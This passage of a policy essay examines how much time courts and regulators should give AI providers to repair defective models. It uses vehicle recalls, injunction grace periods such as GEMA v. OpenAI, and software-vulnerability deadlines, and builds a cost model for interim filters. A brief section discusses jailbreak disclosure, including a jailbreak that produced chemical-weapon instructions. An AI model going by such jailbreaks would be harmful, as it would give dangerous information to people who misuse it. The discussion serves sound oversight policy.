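Suppose that 5,000 of the chatbot's 200,000 daily dosage questions concern children and produce 150 of the 600 dangerous answers. Another 15,000 concern drugs such as insulin, where a small error can kill, and produce 250. Blocking both groups immediately would prevent 400 dangerous answers a day, but it would also block 19,600 sound ones, or 49 for each dangerous answer. Switching off the whole chatbot would block about 332 sound answers for each dangerous one. The remaining 180,000 questions produce 200 dangerous answers a day, which a lighter filter might catch while the provider prepares the repair.

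The ranking can also set the order of the work. The Takata recalls were limited by the supply of inflators, while this correction is limited by the time of the pharmacists who write corrected examples and check the results. They could start with children's doses, and the provider could reopen each topic once its answers pass the test. Each topic would then have its own date, as each group of cars did. But if the provider can only correct the parameters by retraining the whole model, every topic has to wait for the same new version, and the ranking mainly helps with the interim measure.

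A ranking can also be wrong if the evidence behind it is incomplete. In December 2015 an exploding inflator killed the driver of a 2006 Ford Ranger in South Carolina. The driver's side inflator was not under recall, because that type had never ruptured in a programme that included 1,900 tests. The first order also left South Carolina out of the high-humidity region. Later research added South Carolina and California to that region, and NHTSA changed the ranking. Questions to a chatbot are harder to sort by risk than cars, since a parent may ask about a dose for "someone who weighs 18 kilos" without mentioning a child. An official should therefore treat the first ranking as provisional and have the provider check for injuries in the groups considered safe.

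### Driving software under recall law

Recall law already applies to some AI models, because NHTSA can treat a fault in a car's driving software as a vehicle defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla started sending a software correction over the air at about the time it announced the recall, but planned to mail the official warning letters only in February 2024, so the repair reached many cars before their owners were due to get the letters. NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, however, so establishing the defect had taken more than two years.

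In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars with the new software had crashed, and by May the agency was asking Tesla about 20 such crashes. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the correction and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have made any finding public by the end of 2025, two years after the recall.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a more specific fault. They sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one doing this. Bus cameras in the Austin, Texas, school district recorded 19 violations between August and late November, five of them after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its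 cars off the road during the hours when children board and leave the buses, but Waymo declined.

In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the corrected software by 17 November, according to the recall notice. The district reported further violations after that date, and these are strong evidence that the update did not fully cure the fault. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. The district's request was a sensible interim measure, because it would have removed most of the danger to its pupils while leaving the taxis in service for much of the day.

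### Where a chatbot differs from a car

Over-the-air updates remove the delay that caused the Takata deadlines to be missed, because nobody has to find the owner or book a workshop. They also make the usual measure of a recall almost useless for an AI model. NHTSA counts the share of vehicles that have received the repair, which makes sense if the new part is known to work. Waymo had reached 100 percent, but its cars were still passing stopped school buses. A model's remediation should count as complete on the date its behaviour meets the standard under test, even if the provider can install the new version sooner.

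Further training to fix one defect in a model can change unrelated behaviour, whereas replacing an airbag inflator doesn't affect a car's brakes. Training a driving model to stop for school buses might make the car stop for other large yellow vehicles too, and another car could run into it. A reasonable time for repairing a model therefore has to include retesting.

The Takata order offers a precedent for accepting repairs whose safety is still uncertain. Some manufacturers wanted to use a newer Takata inflator as the permanent replacement. It used the same kind of propellant with an added drying agent, and nobody had yet proved that it would last. NHTSA allowed it but required those manufacturers to submit a testing plan with Takata within 60 days. The agency could recall the new inflators if nobody had proved them safe by the end of 2019. An official could accept a retrained model on the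 same terms, letting the provider lift the interim measure while it continues to test the model in service.

Cars and chatbots are hardest to compare in how they are used. Traffic law defines when a car must stop for a school bus, and a camera on the bus can record whether it did, but no similar code covers a general chatbot. People ask it about drug doses for themselves, a dog or a character in a novel, and the same answer may be sound in one case and dangerous in another. An official cannot judge whether three months is a reasonable time to repair the chatbot until someone writes down which questions it must answer safely, and recall law offers little help in writing that list.

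## When courts postpone an injunction

Under recall law, officials start by asking when a repair can be ready. A judge who issues an injunction instead prohibits the defendant from doing something and lets it choose how to comply, so its engineers get extra time only if the judge postpones the date the prohibition takes effect.

American and German judges can both postpone an injunction. An American judge decides whether to issue one at all, and can set its timing as part of the same decision. In Germany, a claimant who proves an infringement and a risk of repetition is normally entitled to an immediate injunction, and the defendant has to justify any delay.

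Most of the precedents come from patent and copyright law, where the claimant loses money and control over its work but nobody's life is at risk. They are still useful because judges had to decide how long a large technology company needed to change a product that millions of people used.

### The four factors

MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online marketplace, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents. The Federal Circuit, the appeal court for American patent cases, reversed the refusal under its general rule that an injunction follows infringement except in unusual circumstances. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected both approaches and held that a claimant must satisfy a four-factor test. A delay can affect whether a claimant satisfies each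 factor, although timing is not a separate factor.

| What the claimant must show | How a delay bears on it |
|---|---|
| It has suffered an irreparable injury | The injury continues during the delay, so a grave or growing one calls for an early start |
| Money would not be adequate compensation | Money may be adequate for a few months even if it is not for the indefinite future |
| The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction | Time to redesign the product reduces the defendant's hardship |
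| An injunction would not harm the public interest | Users have time to switch to something else |

A judge who thinks an immediate ban would fail on the third or fourth factor can therefore postpone the ban instead of refusing it. An order to switch off the dosage chatbot tonight might fail on the fourth factor, because it would also cut off 199,400 sound answers a day. An order to filter the answers tonight and repair the model within four months would be much easier to defend.

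### Five months to change Word

The Canadian company i4i sold software for editing documents in custom XML, a format in which users define their own labels for parts of a text. Microsoft built a similar editor into Word. In 2009 a Texas jury found that Microsoft had wilfully infringed i4i's patent and awarded $200 million. The judge added $40 million for the wilfulness. On 11 August he also prohibited Microsoft from selling copies of Word that could open files containing custom XML. The ban was to take effect after 60 days.

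The Federal Circuit suspended the injunction while it heard Microsoft's appeal. In December 2009 it upheld the injunction but extended the time to comply from 60 days to five months. It reissued the opinion in March 2010. The only evidence of how long the work would take was a declaration by a Microsoft employee, who estimated about five months. i4i had offered no evidence that 60 days was practicable, so the court accepted Microsoft's estimate.

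The five months ran from the original order in August, not from the appeal ruling, so Microsoft had 20 days left when the Federal Circuit ruled on 22 December. Microsoft said that day that it had been preparing since August and expected to have copies of Word without the feature on sale by 11 January 2010. A company that had stopped work to wait for the appeal would almost certainly have missed the deadline. This is a good reason for officials to count a repair period from the first order, even if a higher court later suspends that order.

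The injunction did not affect copies bought before it took effect, so their owners could keep using the editor and getting technical support for it. The Federal Circuit regarded this exception as an important protection for the public. It also noted that few customers used custom XML, which was one of thousands of features in Word.

Microsoft's engineers knew which feature they had to remove, so the estimate of five months was fairly reliable. The provider of a defective model often doesn't know where the fault is, so one employee's uncontested estimate is weaker evidence of how long the fix will take. The exception for existing copies is also less suitable for a safety defect. While old copies of Word did i4i no physical harm, a pharmacy that keeps using the defective version of the dosage chatbot can still injure its customers.

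### Thirteen months at a price

In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2008), the defendant got more time but had to pay for it. A California jury found in May 2007 that some of Qualcomm's mobile phone chips infringed three of Broadcom's patents. At the end of that year, the judge issued an injunction with a sunset provision, which let Qualcomm continue supplying existing customers until 31 January 2009 if it paid Broadcom a court-set royalty. The ban on sales to new customers applied without delay.

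The judge was concerned about companies that had done nothing wrong. Phone makers choose a chip long before a phone goes on sale and cannot easily replace it, and both they and network operators had told the court how an immediate ban would affect them. The Federal Circuit found one of the three patents invalid but approved the sunset provision, which protected the public while enforcing Broadcom's rights.

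The distinction between old and new customers would work well for AI models. A provider could stop selling access to a defective version on the day of the order and give the companies that already depend on it a few months to switch. The provider would lose some growth, but the number of people at risk would not rise.

The royalty is harder to adapt. It compensated Broadcom for each infringing sale and took away some of Qualcomm's profit from the delay. A daily fee would also discourage the dosage chatbot's provider from stalling, but it would not protect people who ask about doses during the delay. At 600 dangerous answers a day, the chatbot would give about 238,000 in the time between Qualcomm's injunction and the end of its sunset period. A filter that stops 95 percent of them would reduce that to about 12,000. For a safety defect, an interim measure has to take the place of the royalty,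 and a payment can only supplement it.

### The German grace period

The German term for a grace period is *Aufbrauchfrist*, literally a period for using things up. It can allow a company to sell off stock or use up printed packaging that the injunction would otherwise bar. The legal basis is the general duty of good faith in section 242 of the Civil Code.

A court can postpone an injunction only under two strict conditions, set out in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court I's judgment against OpenAI. An immediate prohibition must cause the defendant disproportionate disadvantages, and letting the infringement continue for a limited time must not unreasonably burden the rights holder. The Munich judges took these conditions from a 2016 Federal Court of Justice ruling on car seat heaters.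 They added that defendants generally have to accept the hardship that every injunction causes. The ordinary burden of complying is therefore not enough to justify a postponement.

Patent law has gone a little further since 2021, when a statute began to exclude injunctions to the extent that they would cause disproportionate hardship for the infringer or third parties. Copyright law has an express rule of this kind for the destruction and recall of infringing copies, but not for injunctions. The Munich court left open whether the same principle could limit a copyright injunction, because it thought OpenAI would not have met the conditions anyway.

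### Nine songs in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GEMA, the German society that manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of the chatbot based on GPT-4o, with web search switched off. The answers contained long passages of the original lyrics and some invented lines.

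GEMA and OpenAI agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models store no texts and only reflect patterns learned from the data as a whole. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided that the models did contain the lyrics. Simple questions had been enough to make the models output them, and a work can be present as a copy even if it is spread across parameters and nobody can identify a separate record of it. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble training data, but not the copies in the model.

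The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models, "as happened" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000.

A good output filter could largely satisfy the second prohibition within days, but it would not help with the first, because the lyrics would still be in the parameters. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. If that reading is right, OpenAI could perhaps have met part of the first prohibition by moving the models to servers in another country. The judges did not discuss this possibility when considering how much time to allow.

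### Why OpenAI got no time

OpenAI asked for at least six months because of the development work involved. It also said that no one yet knows how to make a trained model unlearn particular content, and that a broad injunction might force it to withdraw its service from Germany. It argued that withdrawal would be out of all proportion to nine songs.

The court rejected the request for two reasons. First, OpenAI had not shown any special hardship, since it could avoid the injunction by taking a licence. Its arguments about education, research and the economy concerned other people's interests, which count only indirectly. Other companies also offered similar models, so the public would not lose the technology.

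The second reason was that OpenAI had already had enough time. GEMA's lawyers had sent it a formal warning on 6 November 2024, a year and five days before the judgment. OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months, so it could have finished one before the judgment. In effect, the court counted the six months from the date of the warning.

The judges also rejected OpenAI's separate request to pay compensation instead of obeying the injunction, because they found that it had been at least negligent. German copyright law allows such a payment only if compliance would do the infringer disproportionate harm and the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The court held that OpenAI had known since 2021 that its models memorise training data. That year, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from the earlier model GPT-2. OpenAI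 confirmed the matches, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper. The judges agreed that no higher court had yet ruled on the main questions, but held that the unsettled law did not excuse OpenAI.

In Germany, then, the infringer could not pay instead of complying because it was at fault, and it could not get more time because it had done nothing for a year after a warning. The American judges in the Word case gave Microsoft five months even though the jury had found its infringement wilful and the company paid an extra $40 million for it.

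### Should knowledge cost a provider its time?

A rule that ignored what the defendant knew would reward stalling. A company could dismiss every warning, keep earning money from the product until judgment and only then ask for the six months it should have used earlier. OpenAI had a particularly good opportunity to act because it was developing a new model anyway. It introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, nine months after the warning. The lawsuit did not establish whether GPT-5 had memorised the nine songs, and the company may have finalised the training data before the warning arrived. Still, leaving nine texts out of a model that a company is about to train costs far less than training a model just to remove them.

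The six months also look generous in hindsight. They would have ended in May 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February.

However, OpenAI had a serious legal argument, and a warning letter is only one party's opinion. A large developer receives many such letters and cannot train a new model for each of them. If every letter set a repair deadline running, companies would have to begin expensive repairs over claims that courts might later reject. The court's reliance on the 2021 study may also discourage developers from helping researchers look for faults, since OpenAI's cooperation became evidence of what it knew. That objection applies less to the grace period, for which the court relied on the warning letter, because a company cannot avoid receiving letters by refusing to take part in studies.

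The more serious difficulty is that retraining takes months, so a provider cannot retrain a model in time to comply with an immediate ban. On the day of the judgment, OpenAI could only filter the answers, buy a licence, move the models or withdraw them. Buying a licence was realistic because GEMA exists to sell licences, but the provider of the dosage chatbot could not fix a dangerous dose that way. If a judge refused that provider time for the same reasons, it could only filter the answers or shut the chatbot down, and its users would bear much of the consequences of its earlier inaction.

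The refusal was reasonable on the facts in Munich, where the company had shown no special hardship and could have paid for permission. For a safety defect, the provider's knowledge should count differently. A provider that has known about a defect for months has no excuse for lacking an interim measure, so it should get no extra time to put one in place. For the permanent repair, the judge can subtract the months the provider wasted from the months the work requires, unless that would cause a shutdown that harms users more than a filtered service would. In that case a financial penalty for the delay is better, as in the Word case.

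### Whether the ban takes effect

The judgment against OpenAI is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* confirmed in August 2026 that an appeal was under way.

GEMA can enforce the prohibitions before the appeal ends only if it first provides security of €200,000 for each. If the higher court overturns the judgment, German procedural law would require GEMA to compensate OpenAI for damage caused by the early enforcement, and the security is meant to cover those losses. A claimant facing that risk may well prefer to wait. There is no public sign that GEMA has enforced the order, so the refusal of a grace period may have made little practical difference so far.

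OpenAI wanted the security to be much higher. It based its figure on the profit it would lose by switching off its models in Germany for about 18 months, until the appeal was decided. The court reasoned that if OpenAI could train a new model in six months, as it had estimated, it had a duty to limit its losses by doing so, and only six months of lost profit could count. Even for that period, OpenAI had calculated its loss as a flat percentage of its subscription revenue and offered no proof.

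The same court ruled on a second AI case on 31 July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), GEMA's testers entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, and needed between four and 176 identical attempts per song to get the recordings they relied on in court. The court again granted most of GEMA's claims, and this judgment is not final either.

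The order against Suno contains no grace period. Because Suno had trained its models in the United States, LG München I (2026) applied American law to the training, including the four eBay factors. It found the injury irreparable because the models were still running and nobody could undo the unlicensed use. Damages could cover past use, but nobody could predict how often the songs would come up in future. On the balance of hardships, the court counted it against Suno that the company had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to get the recordings. On the public interest, it noted that other companies offered the same technology. The judges did not consider a delayed start under any of the factors, although the Word and Qualcomm cases show that American courts use one to soften an injunction.

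Suno also argued that the claim about training was pointless because the training was over. The court applied the American rule that a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur, and Suno had not done so. German law led to a similar result for OpenAI. It had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025 but had not signed a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop the infringement. A provider therefore can't count on escaping an injunction by retiring the defective version shortly before judgment. Retiring it may help users immediately, but a court can still prohibit the same defect in the next version.

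### Asking for time

A defendant's evidence must be specific to the work required. In its declaration, Microsoft said how long one defined change would take, while OpenAI cited general development effort and a possible withdrawal from Germany. For a model, useful evidence would break the estimate down by task, name the people and chips assigned to each, and explain why a narrower measure would not be enough. The provider should submit the same estimate for all purposes. OpenAI's six-month estimate for a new model undermined both its request for a grace period and its claim for 18 months of lost profit.

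The claimant or the regulator also needs an estimate of how long the fix will take. In the Word case, the judge chose 60 days without evidence that Microsoft could meet the date, and the appeals court extended the period to five months. An independent engineer who had examined the plan might have supported a shorter extension or confirmed that Microsoft needed all five months.

Judges also look at what the defendant has already done. A provider's request for more time is most convincing if it began the repair at the first credible warning and can show its progress. It can do this without admitting liability, as Microsoft did when it prepared a new version of Word while arguing on appeal that it had done nothing wrong. A provider that has tried to hide the defect, or has kept signing up customers for the faulty version, has a much weaker case for delay.

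The claimant needs protection while the repair continues. Qualcomm paid a royalty, and GEMA could in theory have accepted a filter and a licence fee for six months. For the dosage chatbot, a working filter should be in place before the judge allows extra time for the permanent repair. If the filter failed, the judge would no longer have a reason to allow the extra time.

### A lawsuit to halt development

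A case in San Francisco may show how far such orders can go. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

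The plaintiffs use those warnings as proof that the companies knew of the danger, much as the Munich court used the 2021 study. But knowing that a technology might become dangerous is different from knowing that a particular model contains nine specific songs. A judge would need evidence of a specific and probable injury before stopping an entire line of research.

The companies would have a weak argument for delay based on engineering time, because they can pause a training run far more quickly than they can repair a model. Their argument about the public interest would be stronger. In both Munich cases the judges could say that customers had other providers. An order against five of the largest American developers would leave far fewer alternatives, and some of those are Chinese companies that a California court would struggle to reach. The judge would also have to define "most advanced"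 precisely enough for an engineer to know which training runs must stop. Even a judge who accepted the plaintiffs' account of the danger might therefore begin with a narrower order, such as a pause on runs above a stated size until outside testers have examined the previous model.

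## Calculating the length of the window

Microsoft got five months to change Word because one of its employees estimated the work would take that long. An official who has to defend a deadline to the provider and to the people at risk needs a better basis for it. Two long-running examples from software security are deadlines that depend on how dangerous a flaw is and a 90-day limit that researchers enforce by publishing the flaw.

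### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws in their software. Since November 2021 it has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a deadline for each. Agencies had three weeks to fix most of these flaws, and one week, two weeks or six months to fix the others. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security company Bitsight, found it unclear why CISA had chosen those periods.

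On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, in which the deadline follows from four questions. Can people reach the affected system from the internet? Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? Can they automate the attack? Does it give them full or only partial control? CISA (2026) named AI as one reason for the change, because it may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. Cybersecurity Dive gives these limits for flaws that attackers are already exploiting on systems exposed to the internet:

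| | Attackers can automate the attack | Attackers cannot automate it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Three days, plus a check for intruders | Three days, plus a check for intruders |
| Partial control | Three days | Two weeks |

Other deadlines run as long as 60 days, according to Inside Privacy. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA plans to review the deadlines against its data once a year.

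An AI regulator could copy the method more easily than the numbers. Two officials who agree on the answers to the four questions will set the same deadline, and a provider that wants more time has to show that one of the answers is wrong. The dosage chatbot would fall into the group with the shortest deadline, because anyone can reach it and it gives dangerous answers even when nobody is attacking it.

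### Ninety days, then publication

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. According to Google Project Zero (2019), whose figures run to July 2025, the team gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the technical details, even if no patch exists. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. A developer can get 14 more days if it commits to releasing a patch within that time.

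For more than a decade before the team adopted this policy, its researchers had let developers choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and developers never fixed some flaws. Since the 14-day extension became available in February 2015, developers have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Google has made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

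Since July 2025, the team has announced, within about a week of reporting a defect, which company received the report, which product it concerns, and when the 90 days end (Willis, 2025). This notice gives no technical details. A similar notice for an AI model would let the companies that build on the model prepare for a new version without revealing how to trigger the defect.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

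Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines speed up fixes, but the team is judging its own policy, and much else changed in the software industry over those years. The team also acknowledges that some companies fix its reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may come from effort diverted from other flaws.

CISA's catalogue allows a better comparison because its deadlines bind only federal agencies. Bitsight scans organisations' systems from outside, so Edwards could see when a listed flaw disappeared. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies met the deadline in 53.6 percent of cases and other organisations in 34.2 percent. The average gap across all deadlines was about 15 percentage points. Agencies may also differ from other organisations in other ways, and Edwards found that larger organisations generally fix flaws faster.

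CISA's own figures support this. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that the number of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which do not have to meet the deadlines. The improvement did not depend on fines, because the directive in force at the time, according to SecurityWeek, did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) also finds that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications fix critical flaws sooner, presumably because of regulatory incentives.

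Still, most organisations miss the deadlines. Edwards calculates that they fixed only 40 percent of listed flaws on time, and that half of the listed flaws were still open after 174 days. The median for flaws outside the catalogue was 621 days, but listed flaws tend to be more severe, so this comparison is a poor measure of the deadlines' effect. Among flaws of medium severity, being listed made almost no difference to how long fixes took.

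### What AI has done to these deadlines

AI has made flaws easier to find and exploit. In July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record at the time, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A security firm told Axios that one attacker needed only nine hours to build a working attack after a critical flaw became public. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* quotes an expert who warns that AI can turn a patch into an attack in 30 minutes.

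Some free software maintainers now doubt that keeping a flaw secret while they fix it is useful. In April, Jeremy Stanley admitted he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists other maintainers who seem to agree, including those of the Linux kernel.

Meanwhile, repairs have slowed. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop. The median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. Axios points out that companies were already struggling before AI sped up the attacks. Shorter deadlines alone are therefore unlikely to reverse the trend.

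Nobody knows precisely how often attackers exploit a flaw before it is fixed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) finds that the share of exploited flaws attacked by the day they become public, or within a week of it, has risen from near zero to between 30 and 68 percent, depending on the measure. But the catalogue behind these figures began only in 2021, which makes attacks on older flaws look slower than they were. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) finds public evidence of a patch for only 15.7 percent of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. AI regulators could avoid this gap in the data by recording, for every defect, when the provider learned of it, when the interim measure started and when the repair was finished.

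### Why a patch is a poor guide to retraining

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if a patch or another remedy already exists, so the three days are the time an agency gets to install something that another company has developed. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) still calls the limit "extremely aggressive", and notes that the guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch. Cybersecurity Dive points out that an agency waiting for a patch might have to disconnect a critical system. The three-day limit doesn't apply to the company writing the patch, and a provider that still has to retrain its model is in the same position as that company.

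Project Zero's 90-day deadline includes the time to develop a fix, but it is meant for ordinary code, where a programmer can find the faulty lines. Even then, the first fix can fail. *Talos* (2017) studied the bug reports of recent flaws and found nine that took two to six attempts to patch correctly. Retraining a large model takes an estimated three to seven months, and a second attempt could take nearly as long as the first.

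The threat of publication would also do more damage with AI models. Google Project Zero argues that its reports seldom help attackers much, because they usually describe only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and time. A jailbreak, however, can be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that criminals could use a published jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. Because of this risk, a regulator would need a penalty other than publication.

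One part of CISA's system does suit AI models. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, lets a provider make a flaw less urgent instead of fully repairing it, for example by blocking access to it from the internet. An output filter can similarly give developers more time to repair a model.

### A simple cost model

How much time a filter allows for a repair depends on how much harm each day of waiting does and how much each day of work improves the repair. The calculation below illustrates this with invented inputs.

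The daily harm of waiting, *a*, is the harm that still reaches people plus any burden the interim measure places on users. *L* is the loss if a hasty repair fails, for instance if the provider removes the filter and the dangerous doses return. After *T* days of work, the chance of failure is e^(−T/τ), where e is about 2.718. A larger τ (tau) means that the work reduces this chance more slowly. If τ is 20 days, the chance of failure is 37 percent after 20 days, 14 percent after 40 and 5 percent after 60.

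expected cost = aT + L × exp(−T/τ)

One more day of work adds *a* to the cost and reduces the expected loss from failure by (L/τ) × exp(−T/τ). Waiting is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens at

T = τ × ln(L/(aτ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies only if L is larger than aτ. Otherwise even the first day of waiting costs more than it saves, and the official needs a better interim measure before setting any date for the repair.

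Suppose that the chatbot's dangerous answers cause one injury a day, each costing $500,000, that τ is 20 days and that L is $20 million. Without a filter, *a* is $500,000 a day and aτ is $10 million. L is twice that, so T is 20 × ln 2, or about 14 days. Now suppose a filter removes 90 percent of the harm, leaving $50,000 a day, but also blocks sound answers worth $50,000 a day to users. Then *a* is $100,000 a day, L is ten times aτ, and T is 20 × ln 10, or about 46 days.

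The official can use the same formula for withdrawal by treating it as an interim measure that removes all the harm but also deprives users of the whole service. The official then compares the value that users would lose each day with *a*. If each of the 199,400 sound answers is worth one dollar, users lose about $200,000 a day. Withdrawal is therefore better than leaving the chatbot unfiltered, which costs $500,000, but worse than using the filter, which brings the cost down to $100,000.

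| During the repair | Daily cost *a* | Best window | Chance that the repair fails | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service, no filter | $500,000 | 14 days | 50 percent | $16.9 million |
| Withdrawn | $200,000 | 32 days | 20 percent | $10.4 million |
| In service with the filter | $100,000 | 46 days | 10 percent | $6.6 million |

Without a filter, 14 days is the best window, but it is still a bad option because the repair is as likely to fail as to work. With the filter, the exact date matters much less. Any window between 32 and 60 days has a cost within 10 percent of the minimum, so an official should spend more effort on checking the filter than on arguing over an extra week.

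The formula assumes that the repair gets a little better every day, which is roughly true of adjusting a classifier or training on corrected examples. But retraining from scratch produces nothing usable until the run is finished. If the first 90 days yield nothing, the best window with the filter grows to 136 days and the expected cost rises to $15.6 million. Without the filter, the same repair would cost about $62 million, three times the loss it is meant to prevent.

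### Deaths, and people who never agreed to the risk

Putting a price on injuries makes them comparable with lost answers, but many people would reject the comparison when someone may die. Repairing the model later can't undo a death, and a court can't compensate the person who died. If the filter lets through a tenth of the dangerous answers, users will still receive about 2,800 of them in 46 days. An official may decide this is too many, regardless of the formula's result.

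In that case the official should set a ceiling on the harm before calculating anything. With a ceiling of 1,000 dangerous answers, the official could cut the window to 16 days, but the repair would then have a 45 percent chance of failing. It is better to require a filter that lets through no more than 21 dangerous answers a day, which keeps the total below 1,000 over the full 46 days.

The formula also combines costs borne by different people. The filter's $50,000 in blocked answers is a small annoyance spread over tens of thousands of users. The other $50,000 represents a serious injury every ten days to someone who probably didn't know about the risk. Tripling the weight on injuries to reflect this difference would not necessarily shorten the window. If L also consists of injuries, it rises to $60 million while *a* rises only to $200,000, and the best window grows from 46 to 54 days. Giving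 injuries more weight mainly strengthens the case for a better filter.

### When the provider supplies the numbers

The official has to get most of these inputs from the provider. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. An official without access to the model would struggle to tell who is right about a particular defect.

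Some providers may prefer not to know about defects in their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a risk can later help injured people prove negligence, which gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

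The formula partly protects the official against a provider that exaggerates how slowly the work goes. A larger τ can lengthen the window, but it also means that each day of waiting achieves less, so the best window is never longer than L/(a × e), whatever the value of τ. In the example, this limit is 15 days without the filter and 74 days with it. A request for six months of gradual improvements would exceed this limit in either case, even if the official believed everything the provider said about the engineering. For retraining, the official would have to add the time until the run produces something usable. The provider could still gain time by overstating L or understating *a*.

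A provider may want a late date even if it reports all its figures honestly, because it bears only part of the cost of waiting. Suppose it bears $5,000 of the $100,000 a day, since most injured users never connect the injury with the chatbot. It would bear all of L, because a failed repair would be public and lead to lawsuits. The best window for the provider is then 106 days instead of 46. A provider that also saves money by postponing the work would want an even longer window.

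### Three ways to correct for this

An independent engineer could estimate the inputs from the provider's logs and earlier repairs, but this takes time, and few qualified engineers are independent of developers. Public records would make it easier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them and publish how long each model's developer took to fix them. After a few dozen cases, an official could compare a provider's estimate with its competitors' actual repair times. Most of those repairs would probably be new filters, however, so the records would be little help in estimating how long retraining takes.

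The official could instead charge the provider for delay. If the provider had to pay $95,000 for each day until the repair is finished, it would face the full daily cost of $100,000 and would choose the 46-day window itself. The official would need to know only *a*, not τ. But a charge for delay alone can also lead to a bad repair. If the provider would bear only $2 million of L, the same charge would make it cheapest to release a repair on the first day, when it is certain to fail. The provider therefore also has to pay if the repair fails. With or without these charges, the filter has to stay in place during the wait.

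The official can also subtract the time that has passed since a warning, as a judge can when postponing an injunction. Project Zero's 90 days start with its report, so a developer that spends the first month disputing the flaw has two months left. Similarly, a provider that received a credible report 30 days before the order would get 16 days instead of 46. If it has done nothing in those 30 days, having only 16 days to work would leave a 45 percent chance of failure. The official should then allow the full 46 days and charge for the 30 lost ones, a total of $2.85 million at $95,000 a day. Both rules count from the day the report arrives, so a provider gains nothing by leaving it unanswered.

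## Writing an order with interim and final deadlines

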